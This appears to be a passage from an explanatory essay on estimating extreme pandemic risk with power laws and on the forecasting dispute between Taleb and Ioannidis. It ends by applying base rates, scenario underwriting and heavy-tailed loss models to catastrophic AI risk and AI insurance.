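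For pandemics about the size of the 1918 flu, however, the simulation gives a higher risk than Marani and colleagues do. Three years at the 1918 intensity would kill about 130 million people today. The simulation produces a toll of that size once every 200 to 333 years, compared with Marani and colleagues' corrected figure of once every 877 years. The simulation leaves out laboratory accidents, deliberate releases and diseases such as HIV and cholera, so Madhav and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound. They warn that the far tail is especially uncertain because a massive pandemic might provoke an unusually strong response or cause society to collapse.

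### Extrapolating to extinction

Estimates become far less stable when researchers extend a curve from recorded epidemics to the death of everyone. In a conference abstract that predates the correction, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would now occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine or treatment became available after one year. To kill half of humanity in a year, an epidemic would have to be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 flu, the most intense in their record.

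In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo showed how much such results depend on the choice of data points. Grilo used Marani and colleagues' data to estimate the share of humanity that epidemics killed in each year from 1500 to 2023. Grilo then fitted power laws to the worst years, with the number included ranging from two to all 524, and extended each fit to a share of 100%.

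| Lowest yearly share of humanity killed in the fit | Yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.202% | 0.02% |
| 1.31% | 0.08% |
| 7.30% | 1 in a million |
| 7.39% | 1 in 93,000 |
| 10.1% | about 10<sup>−34</sup> |

The last fit uses only two points, 1519 and 1520, when epidemics killed an estimated 10.1% and 10.3% of humanity. These values are so close that the line between them falls almost vertically, which makes extinction look practically impossible. Grilo considered two points far too few to support that conclusion, but still guessed that the probability of extinction from a natural pandemic was below 1 in 10 billion per year, much lower than most of the fits imply.

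The data points themselves are also weak. Grilo assumed that early 16th-century records included only about 6% of epidemic deaths, a correction borrowed from an analysis of wars, so the tolls for 1519 and 1520 are about 16 times the recorded ones. The next four years on the list, 1545 to 1548, are hardly independent observations, since they have almost the same value because Grilo spread each epidemic's deaths evenly over its duration. One commenter noted that many of these deaths came from Old World diseases reaching the Americas, which cannot happen again on that scale because no comparable population remains isolated.

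Another commenter, who had analysed the same data differently, found that a truncated power law fitted well. A simple power law predicted more pandemics on the scale of 1918 or COVID-19 than the data contain, and the truncated version gave much lower probabilities for the most extreme events. Grilo agreed that tail probabilities are very sensitive to the choice of curve, and said a simple power law was just one of the options worth considering.

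## What the finding is used to argue, for pandemics and for AI

Soon after *Nature Physics* published the study, its result became part of a policy dispute. In June 2020 Spyros Makridakis and another forecasting researcher invited Taleb and Ioannidis to post essays on the same day about whether COVID-19 forecasting had failed, and then answer each other in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Both thought it had. According to the organisers' account, *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis saw forecasts as necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objected to basing decisions on single-number forecasts at all.

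### Acting before the data arrive

Taleb and colleagues argued that extreme epidemics are too rare for anyone to learn about them in time, and that an outbreak that multiplies is easiest to stop at the start. They rejected the argument that decisions should wait because waiting will bring more knowledge, which they called the delay fallacy. Their example was passengers who doubt the pilot's skill and get off the plane while they still can. They wanted early quarantine for travellers from far away, fewer superspreading events and face masks. They described lockdowns as the result of neglecting these measures, useful for a short time at the start but able to cause lasting damage.

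In March, Ioannidis had set out a different position in *A fiasco in the making* (2020), which warned that governments were taking drastic steps without knowing how many people had the virus. The only closed population that had been fully tested was aboard the cruise ship Diamond Princess, where seven of about 700 infected people had died. From this, he put the US fatality rate between 0.05% and 1% of those infected. If the rate was 0.3% and the virus infected 1% of Americans, about 10,000 would die. If the rate was 1% and the virus infected 60% of humanity, more than 40 million would die.

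Taleb and colleagues read the essay as advice to wait for more evidence. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, called this reading a distortion. They accepted an immediate lockdown when 50 million deaths seem possible, but objected to prolonging it once better data have changed the balance of benefits and harms. The two sides therefore disagreed less about how to respond in the first weeks of a pandemic than the tone of their exchange suggests.

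More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, far more than the essay's lower figure of 10,000. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that 10,000 was one of two extreme scenarios, meant to show how little anyone knew. But in the essay Ioannidis had called the 0.3% fatality rate behind that figure a mid-range guess, and had declined to endorse the other scenario, 40 million deaths. The 10,000 was low mainly because it assumed few people would be infected. If 60% of Americans were infected, the same fatality rate would give about 590,000 deaths.

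Both sides were right that many forecasts failed. Ioannidis and colleagues listed a projection that New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital on 10 April. Another model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Case forecasts also did poorly in later evaluations. In *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two-thirds of the models were no more accurate than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

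Ioannidis and colleagues wanted modellers to publish whole ranges of outcomes instead of single numbers, but those ranges were often wrong too. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers 9.7 million forecasts. While cases were growing in three major waves, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time. In 2020, the statistician Andrew Gelman had already concluded in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

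However, a wrong forecast can still have been a good warning. Taleb and colleagues noted that people who act on a forecast may prevent what it predicts. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* points out that modellers calculated the most alarming tolls for a world without intervention. Comparing those tolls with actual deaths cannot show whether the model was bad or the response worked.

The deeper disagreement is over whether learning more about a pandemic changes its tail properties. Taleb and colleagues held that the scale may change but the tail properties do not, partly because diseases mutate. That seems right for future pandemics in general but too strong for one known disease. A virus that kills at most 1% of those it infects cannot kill more than about 77 million of 7.7 billion people in one pass unless it mutates or hospitals collapse, although nobody could have set such a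 limit in January 2020.

### False alarms and the price of precaution

Ioannidis and colleagues also wrote that the list of 72 epidemics had "astounding selection bias", because it contains only the most noticed ones. Thousands of other outbreaks might have killed more than 1,000 people, and the list has no epidemic originating in sub-Saharan Africa before 1920. Taleb and colleagues answered that extreme value theory is designed to study extremes, and that the list probably includes most or all epidemics of that size. The omissions Corral found make that second claim hard to believe. But adding small outbreaks would not change the tail parameter, which depends only on the large ones.

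The missing outbreaks matter more to a government that has just detected a new one. Of the 72 epidemics, 18, or one in four, killed at least a million people. If there were really 5,000 outbreaks with over 1,000 deaths, the same 18 would be about one in 280. There would be as many disasters per century, but a government that acted on every outbreak would respond about 280 times for each disaster. Whether this is sensible depends on what each response costs.

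Taleb and colleagues compared precaution with wearing a seat belt or buying fire insurance. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted the comparison for hand washing and masks, but likened a long lockdown to a ban on commuting, or to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They pointed to heart patients who stayed away from hospitals, and wanted analysts to consider extreme harms from lockdown as well as from the disease. Taleb and colleagues replied that the disease itself damages the economy. Even without a lockdown, restaurants in Sweden lost many customers because people chose to stay away.

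Ioannidis and colleagues then asked which extreme a government should prepare for, since a distribution has no single worst case. It could prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance, for example, or one with a 0.001% chance. Engineers had to make the same choice for the Dutch dykes, Cirillo and Taleb's favourite example. The Netherlands protects its densely populated areas against floods expected once in 10,000 years and accepts the risk of rarer ones.

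Norman and colleagues did not weigh costs in the usual way because humanity will probably survive any one exposure to a risk of extinction, but not an endless series of them. At a constant 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of extinction reaches 63% after 10,000 years and keeps rising. It also keeps rising at one in a billion per year, only more slowly, so this arithmetic cannot show which risks deserve extreme measures. Taleb and colleagues limited their precautionary rule to fat-tailed processes that multiply and threaten a whole system. This excludes car accidents but doesn't specify how likely a threat must be to justify action.

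### Why they resist a single probability

Taleb and colleagues would not accept the yearly probabilities in the previous section as a summary of pandemic risk. They made this clear when they attacked forecasting tournaments, in which participants give probabilities for yes-or-no questions and earn scores for accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made these tournaments famous, calls the best participants superforecasters. Taleb and colleagues called the use of superforecasters' methods for extreme risks a "masquerade".

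The objection has a simple mathematical core, which Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out as a formula. Let P<sub>K</sub> be the probability that a toll exceeds K. Events above K then contribute to the expected toll

G<sub>K</sub> = K × P<sub>K</sub> + ∫<sub>K</sub><sup>∞</sup> P<sub>x</sub> dx

The product K × P<sub>K</sub> counts every event that exceeds K as exactly K deaths, while the integral also counts the deaths beyond K. If a forecaster correctly gives a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, the product is 100,000 expected deaths, but the integral could be almost any larger number.

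| Shape of the tail above one million | Expected deaths added by the integral |
|---|---|
| Thin (probability falls tenfold per additional million) | 43,000 |
| Power law with α = 1.1 | 1 million |
| Power law with α = 0.62, tolls capped at 7.7 billion | 7.8 million |
| Power law with α = 0.62, no cap | infinite |

A forecaster could score perfectly on the yes-or-no question and still not know which row applies. Expected loss can even rise as events above the threshold become less likely, if those events also become much larger.

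Taleb and colleagues added a result about how errors in a probability affect the estimated toll. In a power law, the toll that corresponds to a probability P is proportional to P<sup>−1/α</sup>. With α = 0.62, halving the probability roughly triples the toll. If every probability from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, the corresponding toll has a finite mean only when α is above 1. This is a good reason not to treat a probability as a measure of loss. It is a weaker objection to estimating the probability of crossing a fixed threshold, such as an epidemic filling a country's hospitals, because the error in that estimate cannot exceed 1.

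They recommended studying the shape of the tail instead, and claimed that tail parameters can be learned from data fairly quickly. The epidemic record offers little support for this claim, because after almost 2,500 years ξ is still too uncertain to rule out a finite mean.

In a footnote to the joint paper, Bar-Yam argued that historical intervals between pandemics are a poor guide to current risk because travel has connected the world. A strain that kills everyone nearby normally dies out with its hosts, but long-distance travel lets it reach new ones. In a mathematical model by Bar-Yam and Erik Rauch, enough long-range movement makes the hosts' extinction certain. The model shows a possible mechanism, but it does not measure how close humanity is to that level of movement, and it leaves out vaccines and modern surveillance. The footnote also weakens the case for Cirillo and Taleb's own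 estimate, because a ξ fitted to events since 429 BC would not describe current epidemics if connectivity has changed the distribution of their sizes.

### The forecasters' answer

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that they had never tried to estimate extreme tails. A US intelligence research agency had sponsored the forecasting tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon resolve, mostly about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 questions over four years, their forecasters' Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probability forecasts, were 25% to 70% lower than their competitors'.

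They used signal detection theory, which compares correct warnings with false alarms, to separate accuracy from caution. The figures below come from illustrative curves based on earlier tournament results.

| Share of real events that trigger a warning | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

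A policymaker who fears disaster can insist on the level of caution in the bottom row. Better forecasters will reduce the number of false alarms at that level, but only slightly. Even superforecasters would sound the alarm for nine in ten harmless outbreaks.

Tetlock and colleagues' strongest point is that precaution also requires estimating probabilities. Taleb and colleagues admit that some risk claims are frivolous, and rejecting those requires some judgement of how likely they are. Without that judgement, anyone with a frightening story could block a technology. Tetlock and colleagues asked whether a prudent US president would have acted differently in autumn 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

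They also conceded that nobody had tested whether superforecasters' skill extends to very rare events, and that it might take centuries to find out. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes asking forecasters about short-term events that might lead to a catastrophe, but this helps only if those events really are precursors.

### A base rate for AI

No AI system has killed on the scale of a major epidemic, so any historical rate for AI has to come from other kinds of catastrophe. In 2023 an AI researcher estimated one from lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Since 1500, 11 of these events had killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of 2% a year. The probability of an event was roughly inversely proportional to the share of humanity it killed, so events that kill 10% would occur at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

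That rule is a power law with α = 1. With Cirillo and Taleb's α of 0.62, the probability would fall about fourfold between 1% and 10% instead of tenfold, and the 25-year chance would be about 11%. A rate of 0.2% a year amounts to one event in five centuries, so the record can hardly settle which is right. (Extending the rule to the death of everyone would give 0.02% a year, but Grilo's fits show how little such extrapolations are worth.)

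None of this 5% concerns AI. The researcher added 10 percentage points for AI as a personal judgement, so two-thirds of the resulting 15% rests on an analogy. The analogy is that large catastrophes either start out global, as a volcanic winter does, or have a way to spread, as pathogens and armies do, and AI systems can copy themselves, adapt to new data and perhaps coordinate. This helps in deciding which properties of AI to worry about, but it doesn't give a basis for the figure of 10 points. The analogy is also limited because an AI system needs computers that can run it, whereas a virus can replicate in any susceptible body.

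One objection is that none of the many technologies people have invented has directly caused a catastrophe of this size, so the estimate for AI should start very low. The researcher accepted this as a reason to start lower, but thought that few earlier technologies could replicate, adapt and coordinate.

Both arguments depend on the choice of reference class. Someone who sees AI as a more capable competitor to humans could instead compare us to the mammals that encountered human hunters. About 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% expected at the usual extinction rate. We cannot determine whether AI is more like steam engines, smallpox or those hunters by counting events more carefully.

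Asking forecasters directly does not avoid the problem. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, by a former employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project that brought together people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI. Much of their disagreement came from differences in worldview. The former employee still defends giving probabilities, arguing that people with different information and experience will naturally reach different estimates.

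### Disasters without a precedent

Anyone who uses a base rate also assumes that the past contains something like the worst that could happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to believe this the Lucretius problem, a term it credits to Taleb. The paper argues that analysts cannot list the possible AI disasters, let alone give each a probability.

They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine and publish the estimates, and the process would repeat as new scenarios were written and real events occurred. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack has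 happened.

This would widen the range of disasters that analysts consider, but the probabilities would still be judgements about events with no track record, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that forecasting skill is untested for such events. Each added detail also makes a scenario easier to price but less likely to happen exactly as written, so a few detailed scenarios cover little of the total risk. Carpenter and colleagues also assume in their mathematical model that the average loss per catastrophe is finite. If AI losses had the tail that Cirillo and Taleb found for epidemics, the average would be infinite unless losses were capped.

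Elija Perrier of the University of Technology Sydney assumes a fat tail from the start in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025). The model begins with data from a comparable process without AI, such as robotic picking in a warehouse. With a small probability ε, it replaces the ordinary outcome with a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the generalized Pareto. Experts choose ε and the tail's shape parameter, ξ, until enough data on AI failures exist. If ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, however small ε is.

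Perrier (2025) also tried to derive a fat tail from theory. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a system that stays safe until some quantity, perhaps computing power or the intensity of attacks, passes a critical level. The loss then grows as a power of the excess over that level. The model uses no data, and its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. The loss has a power-law tail if the controlling quantity has one, but not if that quantity has an exponential tail. The proof also contains a contradiction, because the theorem requires the excess to shrink towards zero as losses get larger, while the growth rule makes it increase.

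Insurers have some actual AI losses to study. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports "signs of thickening tails" in AI incidents. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims, which the company said had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but Trout and colleagues consider those data too noisy for strong conclusions.

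A few lawsuits cannot show that the tail has become fatter. The number of incidents in the same index roughly doubled each year, and more incidents tend to produce a larger record loss even when the distribution of losses stays the same. With α = 1, four times as many incidents would make the typical record loss about four times as large. Trout and colleagues say only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control extreme risks.

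The structure of the market provides a better argument. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm many businesses at once. Those losses would not average out across an insurer's customers the way independent losses partly would. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.
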